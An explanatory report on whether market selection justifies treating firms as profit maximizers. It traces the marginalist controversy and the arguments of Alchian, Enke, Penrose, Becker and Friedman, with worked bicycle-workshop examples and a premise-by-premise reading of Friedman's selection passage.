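# Whether market selection justifies treating firms as profit maximizers

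## What profit maximization means and why economists disputed it

Economists usually assume that firms maximize profits, and textbook accounts of prices, wages and taxes start from this assumption. A firm maximizes profit when it chooses, from all the actions available to it, the one with the highest profit, or the highest expected profit when outcomes are uncertain. Real firms rarely calculate this way, and since the 1930s economists have argued over whether that matters.

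Many economists accept that they can treat firms as profit maximizers whatever goes on inside them, which this report will call the as-if claim. One reason to believe it is the market selection hypothesis, the idea that competition removes firms that do not maximize profits, so that in the long run markets look as if all firms maximize them. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that markets keep the firms that make a profit, and Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that surviving firms act as if they maximize. Both were responding to a dispute about what businesspeople had told researchers.

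### The marginal rule

Marginal revenue is the amount that one more unit of output adds to a firm's revenue, and marginal cost is the amount it adds to costs. A firm can raise its profit by producing more as long as marginal revenue exceeds marginal cost, so its profit peaks where the two are equal.

Suppose a workshop builds bicycles. Each one costs $100 in parts and labour, and rent is $60 a day. To sell more bicycles a day, the workshop has to lower the price of all of them.

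| Bicycles a day | Price | Revenue | Marginal revenue | Marginal cost | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $200 | $200 | $200 | $100 | $40 |
| 2 | $180 | $360 | $160 | $100 | $100 |
| 3 | $160 | $480 | $120 | $100 | $120 |
| 4 | $140 | $560 | $80 | $100 | $100 |

The third bicycle brings in $120 and costs $100, so it is worth making. The fourth brings in only $80. The workshop does best with three bicycles at $160 each. (In a market with so many sellers that no single firm can move the price, marginal revenue is just the price.)

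Economists mostly use the assumption to predict how firms respond to a change. A tax of $40 on each bicycle raises marginal cost to $140. The third bicycle is no longer profitable, so the workshop makes two and charges $180. If the rent rises by $45 a day instead, every figure in the profit column falls by $45, but three bicycles is still the best choice and the price stays at $160. So a maximizing firm passes on part of a per-unit tax to its customers and, as long as it stays open, none of a rise in rent.

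Fritz Machlup was the chief defender of the profit-maximization assumption in the 1940s. In *Theories of the Firm* (1967), he thought economists could use price theory to predict which way cotton textile prices will move if wages go up, but not what the textiles will cost or what a particular corporation will charge for them.

### The marginalist controversy

In 1936 a group of Oxford economists began inviting businessmen to dinner to question them. According to Arena (2008), in *The Marshallian Tradition of Industrial Economics in Oxford*, the group sent each guest a questionnaire in advance, and the economist Roy Harrod gave him dinner at Christ Church. The members then promised him confidentiality and asked questions from about half past eight until the small hours.

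Two of the economists, Robert Hall and Charles Hitch, published results from 38 firms in 1939. They had tried, with very little success, to find out what the businessmen knew about marginal cost and the elasticity of demand, meaning how sharply sales fall when the price rises. *Hall and Hitch on Marginal Cost and Price* (2013) reprints extracts in which they report that many firms, perhaps most, made no effort to estimate either quantity, and that most of those that did thought the figures hardly mattered for pricing.

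The firms used a simpler rule of thumb. They estimated the average cost of a unit at some normal level of output, including overheads, and added a percentage for profit. Hall and Hitch called this "full cost" pricing and thought it could maximize profits only by accident.

The bicycle workshop illustrates what they meant. Its average cost is $120 at its normal output of three bicycles a day. If the owner habitually adds a third to average cost, the price is $160, which is the profit-maximizing price. If the rent then rises by $45 a day, average cost at normal output becomes $135 and the same rule raises the price to $180. The workshop sells two bicycles and earns $55 a day, but it would have earned $75 if the owner had kept the price at $160.

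John Maynard Keynes, writing the same year, reported that most businessmen were surprised that marginal calculations should govern their prices. They thought such a policy "would rapidly land in bankruptcy anyone who practised it". This is also a selection argument, but it is the opposite of the one economists later made. It may rest partly on a misunderstanding of the marginal rule. A workshop that charged its marginal cost of $100 would lose the whole rent every day, but the rule sets the price at $160.

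The Oxford evidence came from a small sample, which Mongin (1997), in *The Marginalist Controversy*, calls unrepresentative. Heflebower (1955), in *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices*, points out that a few of the firms admitted they might charge more than full cost when demand was exceptionally high, and that a larger number might charge less in a deep slump. General Motors computed an elaborate cost-plus price for its cars but usually sold them for less. Heflebower also argued that a firm learns by experience what margin works, given its rivals' costs and conduct, and that this margin does not reflect the firm's own overheads. If so, the habit of adding a third may contain information about demand that nobody in the firm could put into words.

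That suggestion was open to a test. For a maximizing firm with some control over its price,

(price − marginal cost) / price = 1 / elasticity of demand.

In the bicycle example, the left side is 60/160, or 37.5%. The elasticity at that price is about 2.67 (a 1% price rise loses about 2.67% of sales), and 1/2.67 is also about 37.5%. An economist could have checked whether actual margins followed this formula, but Mongin complains that Heflebower didn't try to, even roughly. Heflebower was content to find that margins generally rose and fell with demand, and most American economists regarded the matter as settled on that basis. That evidence seems weak, because a firm can lower its margins in a slump and still be far from the most profitable price.

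The American side of the dispute was about wages. In *Shortcomings of Marginal Analysis for Wage-Employment Problems* (1946), the labour economist Richard Lester noted that a minimum wage introduced around 1940 had raised labour costs in the South relative to the North, yet employment in some of the affected industries had grown more in the South. He sent companies a questionnaire asking how they reacted to a rise in relative costs. By Mongin's account, the most frequent answer was to make production more efficient, followed by labour-saving machinery, greater sales effort, and changes to prices or products. Cutting output and employment, the response economists would expect from a competitive firm, came last. The most frequent answer is also hard to reconcile with the theory, since a firm that can become more efficient when wages rise was presumably passing up profit before.

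Machlup replied the same year. He distrusted questionnaires because their samples are unrepresentative and their wording is ambiguous. He argued that the answers were evidence only against the simplest textbook model, in which a firm maximizes short-run profit under perfect competition, and were consistent with other models of profit-maximizing firms. For instance, full-cost pricing might be a cartel device. If every firm in an industry adds the same margin to similar costs, their prices stay similar without the firms having to meet.

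Seltzer's later study of a case close to Lester's gives this some support. It looked at tobacco firms in Virginia and North Carolina after the Fair Labor Standards Act set a federal minimum wage. Employment in the sample rose, which Seltzer explains by monopsony, in which workers have few other employers to go to. Such an employer holds back on hiring because attracting one more worker means raising pay for everyone. A minimum wage removes that reason, so a profit-maximizing employer may then hire more people. A rise in employment after a wage increase therefore doesn't prove that firms fail to maximize profits.

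But Mongin notes that by 1955 Machlup was treating profit maximization as fixed and everything else in the model, including the type of competition, as adjustable to the context. If the defence allows that much adjustment, it is hard to think of a survey result that could count against the assumption.

The best-remembered part of Machlup's reply compares a firm to a driver overtaking a truck as another car approaches. A theorist describing this would need the three vehicles' speeds, the distances between them and the possible acceleration, but the driver simply judges whether there is room to pass. An economist's equations can likewise describe a decision that nobody reached by solving equations. The analogy is a fair answer to the objection that a lack of calculation refutes the theory. It does not show that firms are as good at pricing as drivers are at overtaking, and drivers get much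 quicker feedback.

Two decades later Machlup judged that the dispute had "ended in a draw", with the marginal rule still in the textbooks and economists still publishing alternatives to it in journals.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, quotes Alchian dismissing both sides of the dispute as "irrelevant". As Alchian recalled it, Lester said businessmen do not think in terms of the theory's cost calculations, and Machlup said they do. Alchian's complaint is easier to understand if we separate three things an economist might mean by saying that firms maximize profits.

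The most literal reading of profit maximization is that managers in every firm make decisions by trying to maximize profit. Interviews bear directly on this claim, and the findings of Hall, Hitch and Lester make it hard to defend.

Someone might instead mean that surviving firms act as if they maximized profit. Only the resulting prices and outputs count here, not how a manager chose them. The full-cost workshop meets this standard at the old rent but not at the new one. So for the claim to hold when conditions change, either a firm's decision rule has to keep giving the right answer, or competition has to replace bad rules faster than conditions change. A decision rule is a firm's settled way of turning what it observes, such as costs, into actions, such as prices.

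The weakest version is that the industry as a whole behaves as if its firms maximized. For example, a hundred bicycle workshops might never adjust their output. If the government taxes bicycles, the workshops with the highest costs start losing money and some close, so fewer bicycles reach the shops and the price rises. An economist who assumed maximization would have predicted the direction of both changes correctly, even though no firm responded to the tax. The predicted size of the changes could still be far off, and the remaining workshops could be wasting money.

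Machlup was mostly defending this last version. He wrote in 1967 that fog slows traffic, but that this does not mean any particular driver will slow down. With only a few cars on the road, he added, the prediction may fail altogether. Lester said he was not trying to connect the single firm with general theory, so the two were partly arguing about different things. The distinction matters because evidence that an industry responds to a tax in the expected direction does not show that its surviving firms are efficient.

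Machlup offered two reasons why the as-if claim should work in competitive industries. First, these industries have so many firms that only some of them need to react as the theory assumes. Second, competition from newcomers pushes profits down so far that anything below the maximum amounts to a loss. The second reason is close to the market selection hypothesis, but it has a gap, which Machlup partly recognized. He called competition effective when it continually pushes profits down to the minimum that firms can tolerate, and he admitted that this defines competition by its effect. Finding out whether real competition has that effect requires an account of how it works on firms that differ from one another.

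### What selection needs

Market selection works only if firms differ. If every workshop sets its price a third above average cost, competition can't favor one pricing rule over another. And if no firm has found the most profitable rule, competition can select only the best of the rules in use.

Market selection can favor more profitable firms only if the differences between firms last. A workshop that prices well this year and badly the next gains ground and then loses it. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* describes firms that have certain capabilities and decision rules at any given time and also search for new ones. Such rules keep a good firm good for long enough for selection to favor it, but they also keep firms doing what used to work after it stops working.

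Selection also requires growth to depend on the differences between firms. In the usual mechanism, which *Innovation and Organization* describes, more profitable firms can reinvest more, so they expand while the others lose market share. This can be hard to see in data. *Systematic Differences and Random Rates* argues that in an industry near equilibrium, growth rates will look random even though firms differ in competitive fitness, and that the systematic differences show up mainly in the early years, when many firms are still entering and failing.

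When all three conditions hold, a simple equation describes the result. Let *s* be a firm's market share, *r* the rate at which it grows, and *R* the average growth rate of all firms, weighted by their shares. Then

change in *s* per year = *s* × (*r* − *R*).

A firm that grows faster than average gains market share in proportion to both its lead and its current share. *Evolutionary Consumers*, by Hummel and McAfee, traces this kind of equation, called the replicator dynamics, to Taylor and Jonker's 1978 work. In that setting, *s* is the fraction of players using a strategy and *r* is the strategy's payoff.

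Suppose two firms start at equal size. One earns 10% a year on its capital and the other 8%, both reinvest everything, and market share is proportional to capital. The better firm earns one percentage point more than the 9% average, so its 50% share grows by about 1%, or half a percentage point, in the first year. Each year the ratio of its size to its rival's grows by a factor of 1.10/1.08, or about 1.0185. At that rate, it has less than 55% of the market after ten years and about 71% after fifty. It takes about 120 years to reach 90%, when it is nine times as large as its rival.

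A gap of two percentage points in returns is not trivial, and 120 years is longer than most firms or technologies last. The time depends heavily on the firms' starting shares, the gap in returns, and how much profit the owners reinvest. If the better firm begins with 1% of the market, it needs about 370 years. If the firms start with equal shares but the better one earns 20% against its rival's 8%, it needs 21 years. If the better firm earns 10% but pays out a fifth of its profits, it grows at 8%, the same as its rival, and its share never rises. The worse firm makes a profit every year in all these cases, so it has no reason to close. Selection can work much faster on firms that lose money, because they run out of capital.

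## Alchian's argument that markets keep the firms that make a profit

Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) starts from the observation that firms with profits survive and firms with losses disappear, whatever their owners were trying to do. Alchian thought this let economists keep their usual tools without assuming that anyone maximizes profit. He warned against concluding that surviving firms are maximizers, although the paper is often remembered as an argument for that conclusion.

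### Why "maximize profit" may not tell a firm what to do

Part of the background to Alchian's argument was his work on aircraft production in the late 1940s at the RAND Corporation, a research organization funded mainly by the US Air Force. Levallois recounts that Alchian studied 22 types of wartime fighters and bombers. Contractors predicted costs with "learning curves", formulas in which each plane takes less labour than the one before. For a run of 1,000 planes, the predictions were wrong by 25% on average. Alchian concluded that nobody could choose reliably between two programmes unless their predicted costs differed by more than the likely error.

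Levallois also connects the paper to RAND's search for a criterion for comparing weapon systems. In January 1950 RAND presented a bombing study that ranked systems mainly by cost per unit of damage, and former aircrew in the Air Force hated how little weight it gave to lives. But Alchian had already written to Friedman, who refereed the paper, about a revised draft in November 1949, so the reaction to that study can't have inspired the paper. The cost work looks like the better explanation.

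A firm has the same difficulty as the Air Force. Suppose the bicycle workshop can build a familiar model that will earn between $80 and $120 a day, or a new one that is equally likely to lose $300 or make $600. Either could turn out to be more profitable. Alchian, who credited this point to the economist Gerhard Tintner, called it "nonsensical" to ask which of two such spreads is the maximum. The owner may prefer one to the other, but the goal of maximizing profit doesn't determine which to choose.

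The usual answer is to compare expected profits, which are $150 a day for the new model and about $100 for the familiar one. Alchian objected that this ignores how much profits vary, and an owner with $200 in the bank would have reason to agree. A firm that always chooses the highest expected profit may not last long, a problem economists later worked out in detail. Still, I think "nonsensical" is too strong, because maximizing expected profit is a well-defined goal for anyone who knows the odds. The aircraft study suggests a more practical objection, that firms mostly don't know the odds.

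### Being better than actual rivals

Alchian focused on what the market rewards instead of what owners intend. A firm needs positive profits to survive, and it earns them by doing better than its actual competitors. Alchian compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf".

Making a profit is somewhat different from beating one's rivals, because badly run firms can make money in a boom and the best firm in an industry may lose money in a slump. Competition makes weaker firms unprofitable only if successful firms expand, or new ones enter, until the price falls below the weaker firms' costs. Machlup's later defence relied on this pressure, but Alchian had already called it very implausible to assume competition so perfect that positive and maximum profits are the same.

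To show what selection could achieve without any intelligence, Alchian imagined thousands of travellers driving out of Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that all the traffic will soon be on it, because everyone else will have run out of fuel. If the stations move to another road, some of the drivers stranded there can set off again, so the traffic shifts predictably even though no driver has changed route.

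The example works only if some drivers start on the right road. It also makes adjustment look easier than it is, because a bankrupt firm has usually sold its machines, while a stranded driver can wait beside the car. When conditions change, an economy depends on other firms, old or new, that happen to suit the new conditions.

### The wage example

Alchian applied his argument to the dispute between Lester and Machlup. Even if every businessman tells a researcher that he doesn't adjust his labour force when wages rise, the industry can still end up using less labour per unit of capital.

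Suppose half the bicycle workshops in a city use six hours of labour and $40 of machinery per bicycle, and the other half use three hours and $70 of machinery. At a wage of $10 an hour, both methods cost $100. If the wage rises to $15, the first method costs $130 and the second costs $115. At a price of $120, workshops using the first method lose $10 per bicycle, while those using the second make $5. Once the workshops that lose money have closed, the average labour per bicycle falls from 4.5 hours to three, even though no workshop has changed its method.

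Alchian concluded that the kind of questionnaire then in use could not test the theory. His conclusion seems right for questions about how managers decide, but it doesn't apply to Lester's employment figures for the South, which record what happened to whole industries.

He also argued that economists' confidence in the predicted effect of a tax or a minimum wage should depend on how close firms were to the optimum beforehand. A firm with a lot of waste to cut, as many of Lester's respondents seem to have had, may be able to absorb a wage rise without laying anyone off.

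### How long luck can last

Alchian used an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel to argue that chance could explain why some firms survive for a century. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. According to Alchian, "about a hundred-odd pairs" would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs.

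These numbers are easy to check. With a fair coin, the chance that a pair has not yet been level after *N* tosses is approximately

√(2 / (π*N*)).

Ten years of daily play is about 105 million tosses, which gives each pair a 0.0078% chance of still playing, so about 78 of the million pairs would remain. If they play only 250 days a year, about 94 would remain. A thousand years means a hundred times as many tosses and leaves a tenth as many pairs, so eight or nine. Alchian's figures are a little high but basically right.

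We can think of the first winner in each pair as a firm and the lead as its capital. After ten years, the average surviving firm would be about 13,000 tosses ahead. Survivors would also fail less often as they aged. About 29% of the firms that survived the first year would fail in the second, while fewer than 5% of those that survived the tenth would fail in the eleventh. Luck alone can therefore produce both large reserves and a low failure rate.

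Long survival is still some evidence of skill, even though almost all skilled firms in this game go broke. Suppose a million firms start, and a thousand of them can win 51% of their tosses. About 39 of these skilled firms never go broke, and after ten years they make up a third of all survivors, up from 0.1% of firms at the start. The other 961 go under, nearly all of them in the first hour.

How strongly survival indicates skill therefore depends on how many firms started and how common skill was among them. Alchian said that no inference was possible without knowing the number of original participants and the size, risk and frequency of their bets.

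Some of Alchian's admirers are less careful than he is. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, Manne and Zywicki (2014) use his paper to suggest that the bureaucracy and conservatism of profitable firms may be useful because they restrain biased decisions. That could be true, but they add that the persistence of these features "argues strongly" for it. The coin game is a reason to doubt that persistence alone is such strong evidence.

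### Imitation and trial and error

Alchian didn't believe that firms really act at random. After showing what chance could do, he added two ways in which firms try to adapt.

One way firms adapt is by copying what successful firms appear to have in common. Alchian thought this explained conventional markups and other customs that look irrational. Such a rule may preserve something that once worked, even if the reasons people give for it are bad. Imitation can also produce innovation, because some firms copy badly and stumble on an improvement. Alchian recognized that a rule can fail when conditions change, and that the firms that drop it at the right time then succeed. Firms also can't easily tell which successes to copy, and may imitate firms that survived by luck, like the survivors of Borel's game.

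The other is trial and error, which economists had used to argue that firms gradually find their way to maximum profit. Alchian thought this required two conditions that real firms rarely meet. The firm must be able to tell whether a trial succeeded, and each step towards the best position must improve on the last. He compared a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can crawl to the top of its own rock, but to reach the top of the mound it might have to go down first. A workshop selling three handmade bicycles a day might earn far more as a factory selling fifty, but if it would lose money at every size in between, small experiments would keep it at three.

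Changing conditions make it even harder for a firm to learn from its own results. If the workshop raises its price in the same month that a rival closes, the owner can't tell which event raised its profit, and learns only whether the result was tolerable. Alchian concluded that successful actions are found because many firms try different things at once, not because each firm works its way toward the best action.

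### What firms try and what survives

Near the end of the paper, Alchian distinguishes the chance that firms try a behaviour from the chance that it survives once tried. How common the behaviour becomes depends on both.

For example, suppose 1% of new firms use a good pricing rule and 99% use a poor one. Each year, 90% of the firms with the good rule survive, compared with 30% of the others. If new firms replace the failures and choose between the rules in the same proportions as before, the good rule's share levels off at about 7%. More than nine firms in ten still use the poor rule, even though selection strongly favours the good one every year. The good rule can take over if its users expand or other firms copy them, but then the result depends on growth or imitation as well as survival. If no firm ever tries the good rule, its share stays at zero.

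Alchian argued that with enough variety, even random behaviour might include the best possible action. He pointed out that if enough people bet at random, someone will win all eight races at a track. But if each race has ten horses, a random bettor has one chance in 100 million of doing so. Firms make many more than eight decisions, usually with more than ten options, so it seems unlikely that any firm has found the best combination by luck.

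Alchian himself was cautious about this. He wrote that survival selects from the actions firms have actually tried, "not from some set of perfect actions", and that an economist who expects firms' responses to converge on the optimum "may be pushing his luck too far". Levallois nevertheless reads him as expecting industries to end up consisting of maximizing firms. That reading has some basis, because Alchian did say that selection may push the surviving firms *towards* an optimum nobody can know, but he never said that they would reach it.

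### Enke's stronger conclusion and Penrose's objections

Alchian made the argument in class while explaining the articles by Lester and Machlup, and considered it too obvious to publish. Stephen Enke, his colleague at UCLA, urged him to write the paper anyway, according to Levallois.

Enke (1951) argued in *On maximizing profits* that if competition is intense enough and lasts long enough, only firms at or very near the optimum can survive. He concluded that economists can therefore predict the long run as if every firm maximized profits, a conclusion Alchian had avoided. Friedman popularized a stronger version of the argument two years later.

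The mechanism is plausible. In the wage example, if entry pushes the price of a bicycle down to $115, the machine workshops just break even and any workshop with higher costs loses money. But $115 is only the cost of the best method in use. If a better layout would cut the cost to $90 and nobody has tried it, competition at $115 doesn't reveal that layout. Enke's conclusion therefore also requires that somebody finds the best method and that others can adopt it.

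Edith Penrose, who had written her doctorate under Machlup, criticized the paper on different grounds in 1952. According to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she accepted the use of analogies to brighten a dull explanation. But she thought an analogy could explain something only if the things compared had enough in common, and that firms and organisms did not. She argued that people run firms for reasons, such as wanting profits, and that a theory that leaves these out is missing a main cause of what firms do. She also worried that comparing business to natural selection gave the growth of firms an "aura of naturalness" and distracted from questions of public policy.

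Alchian replied in 1953 that the biological analogy was only meant to help the reader and that his theory stood without it. Penrose answered by quoting Alchian's own statement that the approach "embodies the principles of biological evolution and natural selection". I still think Alchian was right, since the wage example works without referring to plants or animals. Levallois finds a second analogy in the paper, with physics. The pressure of a gas is predictable although its molecules move erratically, and Alchian hoped industries would be predictable in a similar way. He had learned statistics from the work of Ronald Fisher, who treated natural selection as a statistical process.

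Two of Penrose's other criticisms are harder to answer. One, which Garcia Gojon (2023) describes in *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing*, is Penrose's argument that an economist who could tell which firms will survive would also know how to make a profit. Alchian responded that knowing the conditions for survival is different from knowing how to meet them in a particular case. His reply works for the wage example, where the economist needs to know only that expensive labour favours machines, but less well for the travellers, since anyone who knew where the petrol was could drive there.

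Penrose also asked where the competition comes from. If firms act at random, there is no reason to expect them to undercut each other or move into profitable markets, so Alchian had to assume intense competition that his theory didn't explain. A toy model by Garcia Gojon illustrates the problem. Two firms choose their inputs and products at random. A new random firm replaces any firm that loses money, while a firm that at least breaks even repeats its choice forever. In the long run, both firms earn the maximum profit only 16% of the time. No new firms enter to compete with those already breaking even, so the model leaves out the pressure that Enke relied on. But as Penrose argued, that pressure normally comes from people looking for profit.

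### Becker's random shoppers

Gary Becker's *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) extended the idea beyond survival. Economists had used the assumption that people choose rationally to explain why they buy less of something when its price rises. Becker considered two kinds of irrational shopper, which Peck (2004) describes as those who stick to their old purchases as far as they can and those who choose at random. On average, both kinds buy less when the price rises, because they can't spend more than they have.

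Suppose many shoppers each have $100 to spend on apples and pears, which cost $1 each, and choose at random among the baskets that use up the money. On average they buy 50 of each. If apples go up to $2, they buy 25 apples on average. If each shopper also gets another $50, enough to still buy 50 of each, the average rises only to 37.5 apples, because a shopper can now buy at most 75 apples but up to 150 pears. Peck (2006) shows that a rational shopper with one standard set of preferences would choose exactly these average purchases, so an economist who saw only the totals could not tell whether the shoppers were choosing rationally or at random.

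Becker extended the argument to firms, whose constraint is that they can't go on losing money. The bicycle workshop from the previous section shows how well this can work. At the original costs it at least breaks even at any output from one to five bicycles a day, so a group of such workshops choosing at random among those outputs would make three each on average. After a tax of $40 per bicycle, only outputs of one to three are viable and the average falls to two. If the rent rises by $45 a day instead, the viable range is two to four and the average stays at three. A maximizing workshop would also make three, two and three. (The match is this exact because the demand curve is a straight line, but the direction of the response doesn't depend on that.)

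But the random workshops are not efficient. Before the tax they earn $80 a day on average, when each could earn $120. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013) conclude in *The economic consequences of homo economicus* that Becker's result supports the claim that markets are orderly, but not that they are optimal. If irrational behaviour produces the same demand curves as rational behaviour, then correctly predicting those curves is no evidence that people or firms get the most out of what they spend.

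The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not really got rid of rationality. Langlois (2009) explains in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* that Becker's shoppers take prices as given. Somebody still has to change them when goods run short or pile up unsold. Kirzner argued that a market can't reach equilibrium unless at least some people in it act on purpose.

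## Friedman's argument that surviving firms act as if they maximize

Alchian stopped short of saying that surviving firms maximize profits. Three years later, Friedman (1953) went further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, defending the assumption of profit maximization with two arguments that are easily confused. The first is that economists should test a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. The second is that firms are unlikely to stay in business for long unless they behave roughly as maximizers would.

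The claim that the profit-maximization assumption predicts well and the claim that competition removes bad firms could each be true without the other. If all managers were brilliant, the assumption would predict well even without selection. Intense competition could also remove bad firms while prices stayed far from what the theory predicts.

### Judging a theory by its predictions

Friedman's first example is a falling ball. In a vacuum, an object that falls for *t* seconds travels

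*s* = ½*gt*²,

where *g* is about 32 feet per second per second. By this formula, a ball dropped from a 100-foot roof lands after 2.5 seconds. A compact ball really does take about that long, although the air around it presses at 15 pounds per square inch. For a feather in the same air the formula is hopeless. Friedman concluded that nobody can decide whether 15 is close enough to zero by looking at the number. The only way to find out is to compare the predicted fall with the actual one.

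He thought the same about firms, and called it "largely irrelevant" whether businessmen consult schedules of marginal cost. He wrote that asking them how they make decisions was about as useful as asking octogenarians why they have lived so long. But he noticed that Lester had also offered evidence of the kind he considered relevant, about what happened to employment after changes in minimum wages and under the Papen plan, a German job-creation programme of 1932. Of the other papers Friedman cited from the dispute, only a brief comment by George Stigler discussed this evidence. Friedman also complained that Machlup, who was on his side, came "perilously close" to turning the theory into a tautology.

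In 1957, the economist Tjalling Koopmans objected that testing a theory by its predictions works only if someone says beforehand which predictions count. Friedman had put a theory's implications about individual behaviour in a less important category. Koopmans argued that unless the categories are fixed in advance, a defender can excuse any failed prediction by moving it into the less important one. Vienneau (2007) quotes the passage in *Koopmans On Friedman's Claimed Methodology*.

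Friedman used cigarette manufacturers to show that economists can treat the same firms as perfect competitors for one question but not for another. He expected this treatment to give broadly the right effect of a permanent cigarette tax on retail prices. During the Second World War, it would have given the wrong prediction about output. Costs were presumably rising and the government had capped prices, so perfect competitors would have cut output, but the cigarette firms increased it substantially. Friedman's explanation was that each firm wanted to protect its brand and market share, while an excess-profits tax shifted much of the cost of doing so to the government.

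Friedman was confident that economists would have predicted this. He gave no rule for doing so, though, and elsewhere in the essay he wrote that the ability to judge when a model applies comes only with experience. He dropped the assumption of perfect competition for this problem, but the problem did not challenge the assumption of profit maximization, because a firm that protects its brand largely at the government's expense may well be maximizing its profit in the long run.

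### Leaves and billiard players

To make the economic case, Friedman turned to two examples in which something behaves as if it were solving a difficult problem.

Friedman suggested that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each had worked out where it would get the most sunlight, given the positions of its neighbours, and had moved there. This correctly implies that leaves are generally denser on the south side, and that the difference shrinks or disappears if something shades that side. Leaves can't calculate or move around. Friedman's explanation was that more of them grow and survive where there is more sun, which is a selection process. He said he had thought of the example independently of Alchian's paper, but that the two were much the same in spirit.

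Selection doesn't match maximization as closely as Friedman's leaf example suggests. Leaves that could move freely would keep moving south until crowding made the south side no sunnier than the north. Survival alone needn't equalize the light. Suppose 100 buds open on each side of a tree, and 80 survive in the sun but only 40 in the shade. The south side then has twice as many leaves. The as-if hypothesis correctly predicts that the south side will be denser, but it may be wrong about how much denser, because the 40 leaves on the north side may get enough light to survive but still much less than they would get on the south side.

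Friedman's second example is an expert billiard player, which he had already used in a 1948 paper with the statistician Leonard Savage. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by assuming that he knows the mathematical formulas, measures the angles by eye and does the calculations instantly. The player's skill comes from learning, since he has practised thousands of shots and seen straight away whether each one worked.

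Friedman trusted the hypothesis because players who couldn't get essentially the same results would not be experts. He didn't mention practice. His reason is close to true by definition, because people call players experts when they sink their shots.

Staying in business does not by definition require maximizing profit. A billiard player who makes 60% of his shots will win most of his games and be champion for years at a club where everyone else makes 40%, but a theory that assumes he makes every shot will be wrong about 40% of them. Whether surviving firms are more like the expert or the club champion depends on how good their rivals are, which the billiard example doesn't show.

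Friedman added that if you ask the billiard player how he does it, he may say he "just figures it out" and then rub a rabbit's foot for luck. A businessman may say that he prices at average cost. Friedman considered the two answers about equally helpful. This seems wrong, because pricing at average cost affects the price, while rubbing a rabbit's foot doesn't affect where the ball goes. In the earlier bicycle example, the full-cost workshop raised its price when the rent went up, and a maximizing workshop would not have. So the businessman's answer is a rival hypothesis to profit maximization, and by Friedman's own standard economists should compare how well the two predict.

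### The selection passage, premise by premise

Friedman's argument that selection makes the assumption hold takes up one paragraph of the essay. He wrote there of "expected returns" instead of profits because he accepted Alchian's point that nobody can deliberately maximize an uncertain profit. His definition of the term covers both a firm that wants the highest average receipts and one that also dislikes risk. Those firms might choose differently between the bicycle workshop's familiar model and its risky new one. Friedman set this difference aside as not basic to his subject, so it is unclear which firm selection is supposed to favour.

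The argument can be set out like this:

1. Anything may determine what a firm does, including habit and chance. (Stated.)
2. Some firms behave as a maximizer would. (Unstated.)
3. Firms that behave this way prosper and acquire the resources to expand. (Stated.)
4. They use those resources to expand. (Unstated.)
5. Firms that behave in other ways tend to lose resources. (Stated.)
6. Firms that keep losing resources leave the market, unless someone outside supplies more. (Friedman states the exception and leaves the exit itself unstated.)
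7. Firms keep behaving in the same way for long enough for growth and exit to change the industry. (Unstated.)
8. Therefore, after enough time, the firms in the market behave as if they maximized expected returns.

Sidney Winter examined the unstated premises in 1964, but some of the argument's problems can be seen in Friedman's paragraph itself. Friedman described what happens "whenever" a firm's behaviour is consistent with maximization. That description could be true even if no firm ever behaved that way, so he needs premise 2.

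Premise 7 is also hard to reconcile with premise 1, because selection requires lasting differences between firms. Chance can determine which rule a firm starts with. But if a workshop tosses a coin every morning to choose its price, its past success does not help predict what it will do tomorrow.

Premise 5 may be the weakest, even though Friedman states it outright. After the rent rise, the full-cost workshop wasn't maximizing, but it still made a profit every day. Friedman didn't argue here that competition is strong enough to turn such a profit into a loss. He might have meant that the workshop loses market share to better rivals. That is more plausible, but then premise 6 no longer applies, because a firm can lose market share and still be profitable.

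The exception for outside money covers many cases. An owner may put in savings, a bank may keep lending, or a parent company may cover the losses with profits it makes elsewhere. But outside money can also aid selection. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, distinguish two versions of the argument. In one, firms that don't maximize can't fund their operations from retained earnings (profits kept in the business), and in the other, they fail to attract investors. Friedman's exception makes sense in the first version. In the second, investors do the selecting, so the result depends on whether they can recognize a good firm.

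### What the essay commits Friedman to

Selection was only part of Friedman's case for the profit-maximization hypothesis. He wrote that selection "helps to validate" the hypothesis, but that an "even more important" body of evidence came from countless applications that had failed to contradict it. He admitted that this evidence was extremely hard to document because it was scattered through articles and memoranda on other subjects. Instead, he pointed to economists' long use of the hypothesis and the lack of a coherent, widely accepted alternative.

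This is another argument from survival, applied to theories instead of firms. It has a similar gap, because a theory can last by being better than the few alternatives anyone has developed. Earlier in the essay, Friedman also said that economics is slow to weed out unsuccessful hypotheses and that they are "always cropping up again". If so, the long life of the maximization hypothesis is not very strong evidence for it.

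Philosophers of economics still disagree about whether to read Friedman as an instrumentalist or a realist. On the usual, instrumentalist reading, a theory is a tool for prediction and need not describe the causes of what it predicts. Uskali Maki has proposed a realist reading, on which a theory with false assumptions can still identify the forces that matter. Friedman did write that a good hypothesis "abstracts the common and crucial elements" from a mass of detail, which sounds like realism. Mariyani-Squire (2017), in *Critical reflections on a realist interpretation of Friedman's 'Methodology of Positive Economics'*, objects to the way Maki rereads and rewrites the text, and argues that even the passages that seem realist can plausibly be read as instrumentalist.

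Maki (2003), in *'The methodology of positive economics' (1953) does not give us the methodology*, himself calls the essay an "F-Mix", a pool of ambiguous and inconsistent ingredients from which readers can put together several positions. He finds the phrase "as if" unclear, among other things. That seems right for the selection paragraph, which supports at least two interpretations. Selection could be the real cause of firms' behaviour, with maximization as a convenient summary of its results, or it could be just one more reason to expect the predictions to be accurate.

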